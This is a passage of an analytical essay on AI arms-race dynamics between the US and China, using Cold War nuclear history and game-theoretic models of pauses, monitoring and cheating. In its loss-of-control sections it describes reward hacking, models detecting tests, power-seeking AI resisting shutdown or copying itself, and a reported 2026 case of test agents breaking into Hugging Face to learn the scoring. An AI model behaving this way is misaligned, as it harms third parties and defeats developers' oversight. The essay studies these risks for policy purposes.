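- *The Soviet army could take hostages.* Soviet troops in Germany could have overrun much of Western Europe whatever happened to Moscow.
- *The threat did not fit most disputes.* Stalin blockaded West Berlin for almost 11 months in 1948 and 1949, and the United States and its allies broke the blockade with an airlift.
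- *The offer of a deal looked one-sided.* In 1946 Washington offered to hand its bombs to an international authority, but only once controls applied everywhere. The Soviet Union would have had to give up its own programme first, and it refused.

The American nuclear monopoly may have discouraged a Soviet attack while Western Europe was weak, and it helped reassure the governments that joined NATO in 1949. People who see value in an AI lead can also argue that the shortage of bombs was peculiar to the 1940s, since a company can copy a finished model in minutes and run it wherever it has chips. AI might also enrich its owner without threats. These differences weaken the nuclear comparison more for economic gains than for coercion. By the mid-1950s the United States had well over a thousand bombs and a far larger force than the Soviet Union, and it still could not dictate terms to Moscow. The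 Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) concludes that no American president who faced a real prospect of nuclear war thought he could dominate it or that trying would be safe.

### The debate over China's bomb

China's nuclear programme gave Washington a second chance to act against a weaker rival. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the debate of 1960 to 1964 from declassified documents. President Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb and ordered a very large intelligence effort to follow the programme. According to the National Security Archive (2001), he and his advisers considered bombing and covert paramilitary raids, and American officials discussed preventive action with Taiwan. In July 1963 Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev,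 would help to stop China or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest, and historians still disagree about whether Kennedy meant a military strike.

That October the State Department studied what a Chinese bomb would change. The study found that the bomb would have "direct military value" in deterring attacks on China's territory, the National Security Archive notes. According to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017), the study also found that even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not end the "basic asymmetry" between the two countries. In the study's assessment, the United States would still face border wars and Chinese-backed revolutions in Asia, and could rely on deterrence. Secretary of State Dean Rusk welcomed the study. A memorandum published by the National Security Archive shows that by 15 September 1964 President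 Lyndon Johnson's advisers had provisionally ruled out a pre-emptive strike. China tested its first bomb a month later.

The title of the Diplomat article probably claims too much for one study, since the Soviet refusal and the risk of a wider war also counted against a strike. But the episode is still hard to explain for anyone who expects a leader to use its advantage. The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons, China had none, and officials knew that the chance to stop China would soon pass. They let it pass because the loss looked bearable and an attack looked worse. Richard Nixon visited Beijing within eight years. On another view, they gave up something important, because China's nuclear arsenal is now its main protection against American pressure. An American official who believed that AI would bring lasting dominance might therefore conclude from 1964 that the United States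 should use its lead.

### How might Beijing respond?

Even without catching up, China can respond to an American attempt to lock in the lead. It can restrict rare earth exports, build up its own chip industry, sabotage American projects, or, in the worst case, start a war before the lead becomes decisive. NDTV reports that Beijing has avoided buying H200 chips so that it can develop its own, which would make future American controls less effective. Anthropic argues, however, that China's chipmakers have fallen further behind despite enormous state spending. This argument is strong for the next two or three years but weaker for the next ten.

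A very large American lead could also provoke the kind of preventive attack discussed earlier. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan, American interests or the American AI effort if it believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that Amodei's hostility towards China helps create the danger he wants to avoid.

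The *Global Times*, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, also attacked the call to slow down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes its description of Amodei's proposal as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The newspaper had a propaganda motive, and it ignored that Amodei wanted American companies to slow down too. But he did call for tighter controls on chips and as large a lead as possible, so the charge of containment has some basis. If Washington thinks it can slow down only by holding China back, Beijing has little reason to welcome a slowdown.

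A leader could answer the charge by saying how large a lead it needs and what it would do once it had that lead. But in Anthropic's good scenario, the American lead is still growing after reaching 12 to 24 months, and Chinese companies compete for customers only in a small group of autocracies. Chinese officials who read it would have little reason to expect the controls ever to end.

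## Can shared fear of losing control of AI replace parity?

One country can gain chips, models and military advantage at the other's expense, but loss of control would endanger both. It means that AI systems act against the wishes of their developers and governments, who cannot correct them. A powerful system that escaped control in either the United States or China would threaten both countries, whichever was ahead. Some writers therefore hope that this shared danger could give rivals a reason to stop racing, as parity did in 1972, without the follower having to catch up.

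The danger of losing control of AI does not deter cheating in the way that the threat of retaliation deters a nuclear attack. A country that launched a nuclear attack could expect its victim to strike back. A country that secretly broke an AI agreement might avoid an accident and gain a decisive advantage, while a country that kept its word could suffer from the other's mistake. Shared danger can therefore replace parity only if it makes cheating unattractive as well as making restraint desirable.

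### How developers could lose control

Rendall and colleagues trace the problem to the way developers train AI. The rewards used in reinforcement learning only approximate what developers want, and capable models often find unintended ways to earn them. Developers can see what a model does but mostly not why. Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training, so a model might act quite differently after release. Tests give limited reassurance, because frontier models can often detect them and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

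A system with the wrong goals could do great harm without being hostile. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and impossible to reach once someone switches the system off, so a very capable system would have reason to gather resources and avoid being stopped. Rendall and colleagues expect that a superintelligence could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running.

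Nobody knows how likely people are to lose control of AI. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 40 per cent gave at least a 50 per cent chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence that year and concluded that nobody could be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large threat to human survival or that they pose none.

Rendall and colleagues cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as one case of AI systems knowingly breaking rules to earn a reward. OpenAI was testing agents on cyber tasks when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that its main purpose seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring worked. The incident is weak evidence that developers could lose control permanently, because these agents were far from superintelligent and OpenAI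 contained them. It is better evidence that developers can lose control of present systems without noticing. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents were the likely attackers until 20 July.

### The argument from shared danger

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that two beliefs a supporter of racing must already hold imply that the race is extremely dangerous. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The second is that governments understand this and act mainly to survive. The first belief gives states a reason to race, and the second means they would act on it. The paper does not estimate the chance of losing control.

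1. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat its maker's army. If the maker lost control of it, the maker would be as helpless as everyone else.
2. A decisive advantage probably requires very fast progress, because slower progress would give other states time to catch up or intervene.
3. Fast progress makes control harder. Methods that work on one generation of AI may fail on a far stronger one, and developers would have little time to find new ones.
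4. Racing makes this worse, because it moves researchers and chips from safety to making models more capable.
5. Even a superintelligence that obeyed its makers would give the few people in charge of it overwhelming power over their fellow citizens, which could end American democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed governments would rather nobody built superintelligence than race to build it first.

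The first step is the strongest, since it follows almost directly from the belief in a decisive advantage. The second is weaker because a leader might pull away gradually, as in Forethought's example of one economy outgrowing the rest. Katzke and Futerman accept that this is possible but think rivals would see it coming, and that the technology would spread in the meantime. The third step shows that speed raises the risk, but not how high the risk becomes. A government that thinks control is fairly easy could accept every step and still think the risk is worth taking.

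The argument also has little force against an official who wants a general technological lead but does not expect superintelligence to be decisive. Katzke and Futerman wrote in December 2024 that this was still the dominant view in American politics, and they did not think it required a race to superintelligence.

Rendall and colleagues start instead from three ways a race could go wrong: the United States could lose, the race could cause a war, or humans could lose control. Strategists know the first two from earlier arms races, but the third means that a state can lose everything by winning the race. They add that the least cautious developer may set the level of danger for everyone, which is known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten developers each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe to release. If their errors are independent, there is about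 a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them releases it. The country leading the race therefore cannot protect itself just by being careful, so it has a reason to care how its rival builds AI.

Katzke and Futerman describe the two governments' choice as a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it expected the other to do the same. In their example, each state's payoff is 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival is also holding back. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still give each state enough confidence to hold back. Katzke and Futerman think political will is a bigger obstacle than verification.

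### When cheating still pays

Gan instead assumes that a state gains by advancing alone while its rival pauses. He values each country's survival at 1 and control over the future at an additional 4. If both pause or both advance, each expects half of the control. A country that advances spends 0.8 on development, while one that pauses spends 0.2. The probability of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value to both is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do.

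- If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.
- A country that advances alone gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.
- A country that waits while its rival advances gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.
- If both advance, each gets 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
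| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Both countries do better by pausing together, which brings each 2.5, than by racing, which brings each 1.0. But each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the other pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the other advances. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and without some means of catching or punishing cheats the two countries end up racing. A lone advance brings the two countries 3.8 in total, compared with 5 for a joint pause, but the cheat still gains because its rival bears much of the harm.

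A greater risk of catastrophe can remove the temptation to cheat. If p is the chance that a lone advance ends in catastrophe, cheating is worth (1 − p) × 5 − 0.8. This falls below 2.5, and cheating stops being worthwhile, when p is above 34 per cent. Below that level the game is the prisoner's dilemma that Gan describes, and above it the game can become the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. The two accounts therefore differ less in their logic than in their assumptions about the danger and benefit of a lone advance.

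Gan did not estimate these values from evidence, and the threshold depends on them. The table shows the effect of changing the value of control while keeping his other figures.

| Value of control (survival = 1) | Chance of catastrophe above which cheating stops paying |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 4 | 34% |
| 10 | 45% |

Fear of catastrophe deters cheating more easily when there is less to win. China's nuclear weapons may therefore help, because they limit what an American lead in AI could achieve and so lower the value of control. Even a government that cared only about control would no longer gain by cheating on a joint pause once cheating carried a 55 per cent chance of catastrophe, if the pause itself still carried only 10 per cent.

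Passing the threshold does not guarantee restraint either. Suppose a lone advance and a race each carry a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe. Cheating is then worth 2.2, which is less than a joint pause is worth, but a country that paused alone would get only 0.4. A country should therefore pause only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too. The one-in-nine figure above comes from Katzke and Futerman's example, in which racing is so disastrous that joint restraint is worth ten times as much.

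Too much fear can also make cheating safer, because a country that expects its rival to be too frightened to respond has less to lose. A country that discovers a breach can restart its own programme, but it will do so only if racing seems better than waiting. With Gan's values, waiting is worth 0.6, and racing is worth less than that once the chance of catastrophe exceeds about 53 per cent. In Gan's simulation of fast AI progress, an immediate race would carry an 80 per cent risk, so the leader's threat to restart would not be believable until about six months later, when safety research during the pause had lowered the risk. Fear works best when it is strong enough to discourage a country from advancing alone, but not so strong that nobody would respond if one did.

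Monitoring can also deter cheating by making it more likely to be detected. In this game, though, an agreement would then depend on how the rival would respond to a breach, and fear of losing control would mainly explain why both sides wanted one.

### Different judgements of the same danger

The calculations use one probability for both countries, but each government will act on its own estimate. If Beijing put the danger of a lone advance at 40 per cent and Washington put it at 15, with the rest of Gan's values unchanged, cheating would be worth 2.2 to Beijing and 3.45 to Washington. Beijing would keep its word if it trusted Washington, but Washington would be tempted to cheat, so the more frightened side is easier to exploit. Washington could also be the more frightened side, since the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy found more doubt about superintelligence among influential people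 in China than in the United States.

A leader may also trust its own safety work more than its rival's. Katzke and Futerman give the example of an American government that is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. The government also sees a 20 per cent chance that, if it holds back, China will build a superintelligence that either escapes control or puts the United States at China's mercy. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead, even though this risks everyone's survival. It would hold back if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10 per cent. It would also hesitate if it thought Chinese domination less than half as bad as extinction.

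People have disagreed about that last comparison before. When Manhattan Project scientists discussed whether the first atomic bomb test might set the atmosphere on fire, the physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Rendall and colleagues quote, cites the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. A government that reasoned like Compton would value control far less than Gan's 4, and one that followed the slogan would value it more.

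American officials already tend to see Chinese models as the main danger. In November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called them dangerous and said that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. He was talking about cyber attacks, but the same reasoning easily applies to loss of control. If American officials expect a Chinese system to be more likely to go wrong, fear of an accident gives them a reason to build advanced AI first. Aschenbrenner's argument for a large lead is similar, since he wanted the United States to use part of that lead to make superintelligence safe.

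Rendall and colleagues object that his plan assumes that China would not attack first, that Washington could then impose its rules without unacceptable losses, and that Washington would care enough about safety to try. They also warn that early success in controlling AI could make companies and governments complacent, much as decades without nuclear war have made people assume that deterrence will always work.

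Talk of a race can cause one. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is clearly racing towards superintelligence. They see none of the secrecy and tight technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its own limits on chip sales. They cite Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who finds that people linked to the United States have created and promoted nearly all of the story that such a race is under way. Beijing might start racing if it came to believe that story. Governments often hear the warning that everyone could lose, which gives them a reason to slow down, together with the warning that whoever loses the race loses everything, which may frighten them into speeding up.

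The danger of losing control of AI gives both sides an interest in each other's safety, which is unusual between military rivals. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Rendall and colleagues argue that governments should likewise share methods for controlling AI, since nobody gains if a rival loses control. In Gan's simulation, a two-year joint pause cuts the chance of catastrophe to 7 per cent if the first country to finish can then make the other's AI harmless, but the chance is still 79 per cent if it cannot and the follower completes its own programme with weaker safety research. The leading country might therefore want to share its safety methods. But a method that makes a model follow instructions reliably would also make it more useful to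 an army, so governments may share tests more willingly than techniques.

### The talks of 2026

Both governments had acknowledged the danger in writing before their 2026 talks. In November 2023, at a summit in Britain, the United States and China joined other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of serious and even catastrophic harm from the most advanced AI. A month earlier, China had published its Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for AI to remain under human control. It also opposed exclusive groups and "technological monopolies" that hold back other countries' AI. Beijing has linked its concern about control to its complaint about American restrictions, which makes it harder for Washington to discuss control alone.

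President Trump and President Xi met at the White House in September 2026 and agreed to hold regular talks on AI. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House fact sheet announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November, and a separate channel for reporting AI incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the talks are not necessarily limited to systems far beyond human ability. It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report.

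Bessent, who had worked on the channel with Chinese officials before the summit, described its purpose in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". He said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems, but warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide. Exchanging test methods comes close to the joint safety work that Rendall and colleagues recommend, and neither country would have to build anything more slowly to do it.

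Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC they agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. According to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, he expected the agreement to have no effect on the competition for AI supremacy. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips.

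VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Reuters and VOA describe an understanding between the two presidents, not a session of officials, so it is uncertain whether the dialogue held the November meeting the White House had promised. Bessent had said only that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue.

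Beijing's account was broader and vaguer. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had urged Trump to cooperate with China on reducing AI's security risks and keeping the technology "under human control". The wording matches China's 2023 position and could cover both military commands and systems that escape their developers, but it doesn't specify who has to do what.

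The military understanding covers a different problem from the one Katzke and Futerman fear. It requires a person to take part in the decision to launch a major operation, which guards against commanders handing that decision to machines. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so they can decide faster than their opponents, and warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, so a rule about military operations would not have applied to them.

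Trump himself seems only mildly worried about AI. In Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", and his administration opposes any global rules that would control it. He told reporters afterwards that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and that both wanted moderate safety regulations that would not destroy trillions of dollars of value, according to *Bessent*, an Epoch Times report (Frudd, 2026). He also repeated that whoever wins the race wins. He has not publicly put the chance of catastrophe anywhere near 34 per cent.

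Other Americans are more worried. Alexandr Wang, who helped write *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that he found it hard to imagine people staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, replied by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Some people in the American AI industry and in Congress thus share the fear that Katzke and Futerman rely on, but the people conducting the talks with China have not made it their policy.

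### A hotline for AI

Some commentators have compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, which was actually a pair of teleprinter links between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. On 20 June 1963, the two governments signed an agreement to set up a direct link, which opened on 30 August. In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship, so that the Soviet Union would not mistake them for an attack.

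An AI channel could prevent a similar mistake. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked a Chinese power company instead, Beijing might have concluded that the American government had ordered the attack. A quick message from Washington could have made an accident easier to believe. But Washington could have sent it only after OpenAI reported the incident, and OpenAI took about a week to identify the agents as its own. Beijing would also have had to believe the message, and a government that had ordered such an attack would have every reason to send the same one. In 1967, Soviet ships in the Mediterranean could check the hotline message by watching what the American aircraft did next.

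A channel used mainly in emergencies is also of little use if one government refuses to answer as a way to show anger. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States.

The 1963 agreement shows that rivals do not need parity to talk. The United States was well ahead in nuclear weapons at the time, but the link required neither side to give up any military advantage. For that reason, it also did little to slow the arms race. The Soviet Union went from roughly a hundred land-based intercontinental missiles in 1963 to 1,618 launchers under the 1972 freeze. The AI channel is limited in the same way, because it covers communication after something has gone wrong and does not restrict what models either country trains or how much compute it uses. Neither the channel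 nor the dialogue changes the payoffs in Gan's table, except perhaps by making an accident slightly less likely to turn into a war.

A closer model for its next stage is the agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in September 1971. Each side had to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and create a risk of war, and of unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems. Each also had to give notice of missile tests that went beyond its own territory towards the other. American and Chinese officials could write a similar list of AI incidents to report without settling who is ahead. It might include an AI system attacking targets abroad without orders, an AI system copying itself outside its developer's control, and the theft of a model that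 could do either.

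## Is an agreement more stable between equals?

The Cold War suggests that the United States and China would find it easier to limit AI once China had caught up, because equal powers can accept equal limits and neither has a lead to protect. Recent models of AI agreements give less reason to wait for parity. In some of them, a pact between a leader and a follower lasts longer than one between equals, because a follower that cheats takes longer to benefit.

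During a pause, both countries could stop making their AI more capable and still keep adding chips to serve customers. A country that later cheated would then have more compute to do it with. Its rival's response window would run from the start of this breakout until it became decisive. A 1989 US government paper on START, a treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons, similarly distinguished between collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time.

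### A pause with a time limit

Gan adds monitoring to his game of pausing and advancing, in which a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country, an unanswered breakout 3.2 and a race 1.0. A country that discovers its rival's breakout in time can restart its own programme, and the two are then in an ordinary race. In his main example, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a halted leader, so the leader has 12 months to discover a breakout and restart.

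1. Cheating has to be a bad bet. A country that breaks out gets 1.0 if its rival discovers it in time and 3.2 if not, compared with 2.5 for keeping its word. Cheating stops paying once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32 per cent.
2. That chance depends on monitoring and time. If inspectors would discover a breakout at a rate of m a month, their chance of doing so within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). It reaches 32 per cent when mw is about 0.383. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032, so inspectors could take 31 months on average to find a breakout and still deter one.
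3. Monitoring has to be worth its price. Each country pays 27m, and a pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither will accept m above 0.056.
4. Dividing 0.383 by 0.056 gives the shortest workable window, about 6.9 months.

The leader's window starts well above that level and then shrinks.

| Months since the pause began | Window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of the pact after paying for monitoring |
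|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so after month 18.9 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Neither has cheated, and the visible gap between them has not changed.

The pact's end date depends heavily on the assumptions. Gan assumes compute doubles every six months. If it doubled every three, the pact would end at month 10.9, and a two-month delay between discovering a breakout and restarting would have the same effect. Halving the price of monitoring would extend the pact to month 31.8, while doubling the price would prevent the pact from starting.

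In this example, a country that broke out despite this kind of deterrence would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring, far more than either country would pay for. A government that thought its survival was at stake would probably not accept a one-in-three chance of discovering a breakout in time, so a real pact would need much cheaper monitoring than the example assumes.

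### Rivals that are more alike

Gan then makes the two countries more similar, first in compute and then in capability.

| The two countries | Window at the start (months) | The pact lasts until |
|---|---|---|
| Follower 6 months behind, 81% of its progress from diffusion | 12.0 | Month 18.9 |
| Follower 6 months behind, 41% from diffusion | 7.6 | Month 2.5 |
| Follower 6 months behind, none from diffusion | 6.0 | Never starts |
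| Follower 6 months behind, with equal compute and no diffusion | 4.4 | Never starts |
| Equal in both, a 6-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | Never starts |
| Equal in both, a 9-month lead is decisive | 9.0 | Month 5.7 |
| Equal in both, a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | Month 12.4 |
| Equal in both, an 18-month lead is decisive | 18.0 | Month 22.8 |

As a follower approaches a halted leader, it gains less from diffusion, but its own research continues to move it forward. A follower with as much compute as the leader would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, because the leader had fewer chips when it made the same progress. Deterring that follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and neither country would pay for that much. If monitoring cost half as much, the shortest workable window would fall to about 3.4 months, and a pact could at least begin.

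If the two countries are equal in capability too, a secret advance puts the cheat ahead from the first day. The result then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a lead of 12 months of progress is decisive, the window after d months of pause is 12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12)). The window is 12 months at the start, 7.0 after one year and 3.9 after two. Equals can keep a pact for longer than the leader and follower in the main example only if a decisive lead is more than about 15.5 months.

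Gan derives the time the follower would need to break out, but he simplifies the leader's case by assuming that its breakout would take 12 months to become decisive, however much compute it adds. If the leader's window also shrinks as compute grows, it runs out before the follower's and the pact ends at month 12.4. The follower therefore has at least as much reason as the leader to want good monitoring.

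In Gan's model, a pact does last longer when both countries expect equal shares of control over the future. In the main example each expects half, whether they pause or race. If the leader expected 55 per cent, the pact would end at month 10.8, and at 60 per cent it would end at month 2.9, because the follower would gain less from the pause and find cheating more tempting. A larger lead in AI would probably both give the leader more time to respond and leave the follower a smaller share. Gan does not link these two effects, so his model cannot show whether a narrower gap would make a pact last longer overall. It does show that a pact can be hard to keep even when both sides think its terms are fair.

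### When the threat to restart is empty

The pact depends on each country believing that its rival would restart after discovering a breakout. As the previous section explained, a country that expected a race to end in catastrophe would rather wait than join it, so its rival could cheat without fear of discovery, even with more inspectors.

In Gan's simulation, where an immediate race carries an 80 per cent risk, safety research makes the threat to restart believable after 6.1 months. The pact then holds only until month 10.4, when monitoring becomes too expensive. For the first six months, both governments would have to keep their word without a credible penalty for cheating. A penalty that did not involve joining the race, such as sabotaging the cheating government's data centres, might cover this period, but it would bring back the risks of false alarms and escalation.

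If the danger were much lower, with a 28 per cent chance that a race ends in catastrophe, the threat to restart would be believable from the start, but avoiding the race would be worth less. At the assumed cost of monitoring, the pact would fail almost at once, and at half that cost it would last about five months. Committing both countries to the same safety research makes the pause itself safer, so in the main example the pact lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9.

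### What nuclear parity had that this model lacks

In Gan's game, a country that keeps its word can do nothing once the other's breakout succeeds. In 1972, by contrast, either superpower could have retaliated from submarines at sea even after the other had secretly built up its missiles, so late discovery was tolerable and monitoring did not have to be perfect. Each superpower's ability to retaliate mattered more than the equality between them.

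Nothing in the AI balance provides this protection, but both countries still have nuclear weapons, which Gan leaves out. His figures allow a rough estimate of how much these weapons might help. If they cut the value of a successful breakout from 3.2 to 2.8 and changed nothing else, the shortest workable window would fall from 6.9 to about 3.3 months. Two equal countries for which a six-month lead was decisive could then keep a pause for almost a year, whereas at 3.2 they could not start one. If a breakout were worth no more than 2.5, neither would have a reason to cheat. The effect depends on both governments trusting their nuclear forces, which an AI breakout might threaten.

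The dates in these examples are not forecasts, because Gan assumed the payoffs and the price of monitoring and took the catch-up time from a single scenario. The paper has not been peer-reviewed. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, though he checked the results himself. He leaves out false alarms, which would make monitoring less useful, and repeated renewals, which might make cooperation easier.

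The model also treats being overtaken as a disaster in itself, although the follower's lead may be temporary. In one simulation, the follower breaks out of a 36-month pause on the first day and the leader does not respond until the pause ends. The follower overtakes, but the leader still reaches AI better than top human experts first, in month 39.6. Once ahead, the follower has nothing left to copy, and its own research runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's speed. A follower's breakout is therefore decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example in a cyber attack.

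The general result is more reliable than the dates. Doubling the scenario's period of rapid AI progress to 36 months moves the end of the pact only from month 18.9 to month 19.1. But the window shrinks only because compute keeps growing, so an agreement that also froze each country's stock of chips would stop it from shrinking.

### Does falling behind make a country reckless?

Without an agreement, the size of the gap affects how much risk each country takes. In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, discussed earlier, the danger is greatest when the race is visibly close. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, finds an exception. In its model, two states can each use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. Using it early might win the race but might also cause a disaster that harms both.

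In a simplified example, a disaster counts as a loss of 1 and a rival's victory as a loss of e, which rises with the hostility between the two. A follower expects to lose if it waits. If it gambles on its best technology, it has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, a 30 per cent chance of winning and a 50 per cent chance of losing to the rival. Its expected loss is then 0.2 + 0.5e, compared with e if it waits. Gambling is therefore better if e is above 0.4, or 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. With the same risk of disaster but only a 5 per cent chance of winning, e would have to be above 0.8.

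A hostile follower that is close enough to have a real chance is most tempted to cut corners. If it caught up, it could use equally powerful technology that it understood better, and the danger to both countries would fall. A weak follower, or one that could live with its rival's victory, does better to wait. Catching up raises the danger for that kind of follower and its rival.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) found some of the same behaviour in people. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. They also responded to their opponent's earlier moves, so differences in individual appetite for risk do not fully explain the result. Governments have advisers, laws and far more to lose, so the experiment supports the mechanism but cannot show how strongly it would affect Beijing.

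China may now be in the dangerous middle. It is four to nine months behind in released models and far behind on the hardest cyber tasks, but not so far behind that it would give up. A similar middle position may also be the best one for a deal. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) models a deal in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the follower stops pursuing the most powerful technology. A leader that is far ahead has little reason to share discoveries in exchange for that promise, and a follower that is almost level would rather race. When the rewards of winning are high, the two can avoid a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. On these models, an intermediate gap could therefore make a deal possible and also make the lack of one more dangerous.

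### The danger of being watched

Gan includes the financial cost of monitoring but not the risk that it will expose secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this risk is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to show that it is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. For example, an inspector who confirms a missile's location also learns where to target it. If no level of openness meets both requirements, the states will keep arming, even though both would be better off stopping.

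Satellites avoided much of this problem in 1972, but AI inspectors would have to go inside data centres. The leader has more to lose if inspectors learn its secrets, while the follower might fear that they would map its data centres for a later attack.

The risk of exposing secrets could prevent a pact by itself. In his main example, Gan assumes a monitoring price of 27, and no pact can start if the price rises above 47. Both countries would therefore refuse if the risk to their secrets added three-quarters to the price. Near equals would refuse at a lower price, because they need more monitoring. But a leader has fewer secrets worth protecting from a rival that is almost level, so parity might also make inspections less risky.

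Verification matters only if both governments want a deal. According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States has an advantage in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thought this complicated any talks on cooperation, and that the September summit's modest results might be close to the limit of what the relationship allowed.

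Such a belief can shorten the pact, as a small change to Gan's example shows. Suppose the follower expects 60 per cent of the control over the future if it races and 50 per cent under a pause. Racing is then worth 1.24 to the follower instead of 1.0. The shortest workable window rises from 6.9 to about 9.5 months, and the pact ends around month nine instead of month 19. If the leader were equally optimistic about its own chances, the bargain would be even harder. Such confidence is hard to correct because neither government can see the other's best models.

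### Why restraint becomes harder with time

Waiting for parity might still make sense if governments could limit AI as easily in five years as they can now. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that they probably could not. He describes a possible agreement that would ban training above a set amount of compute and gather large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and then asks what could make it unworkable.

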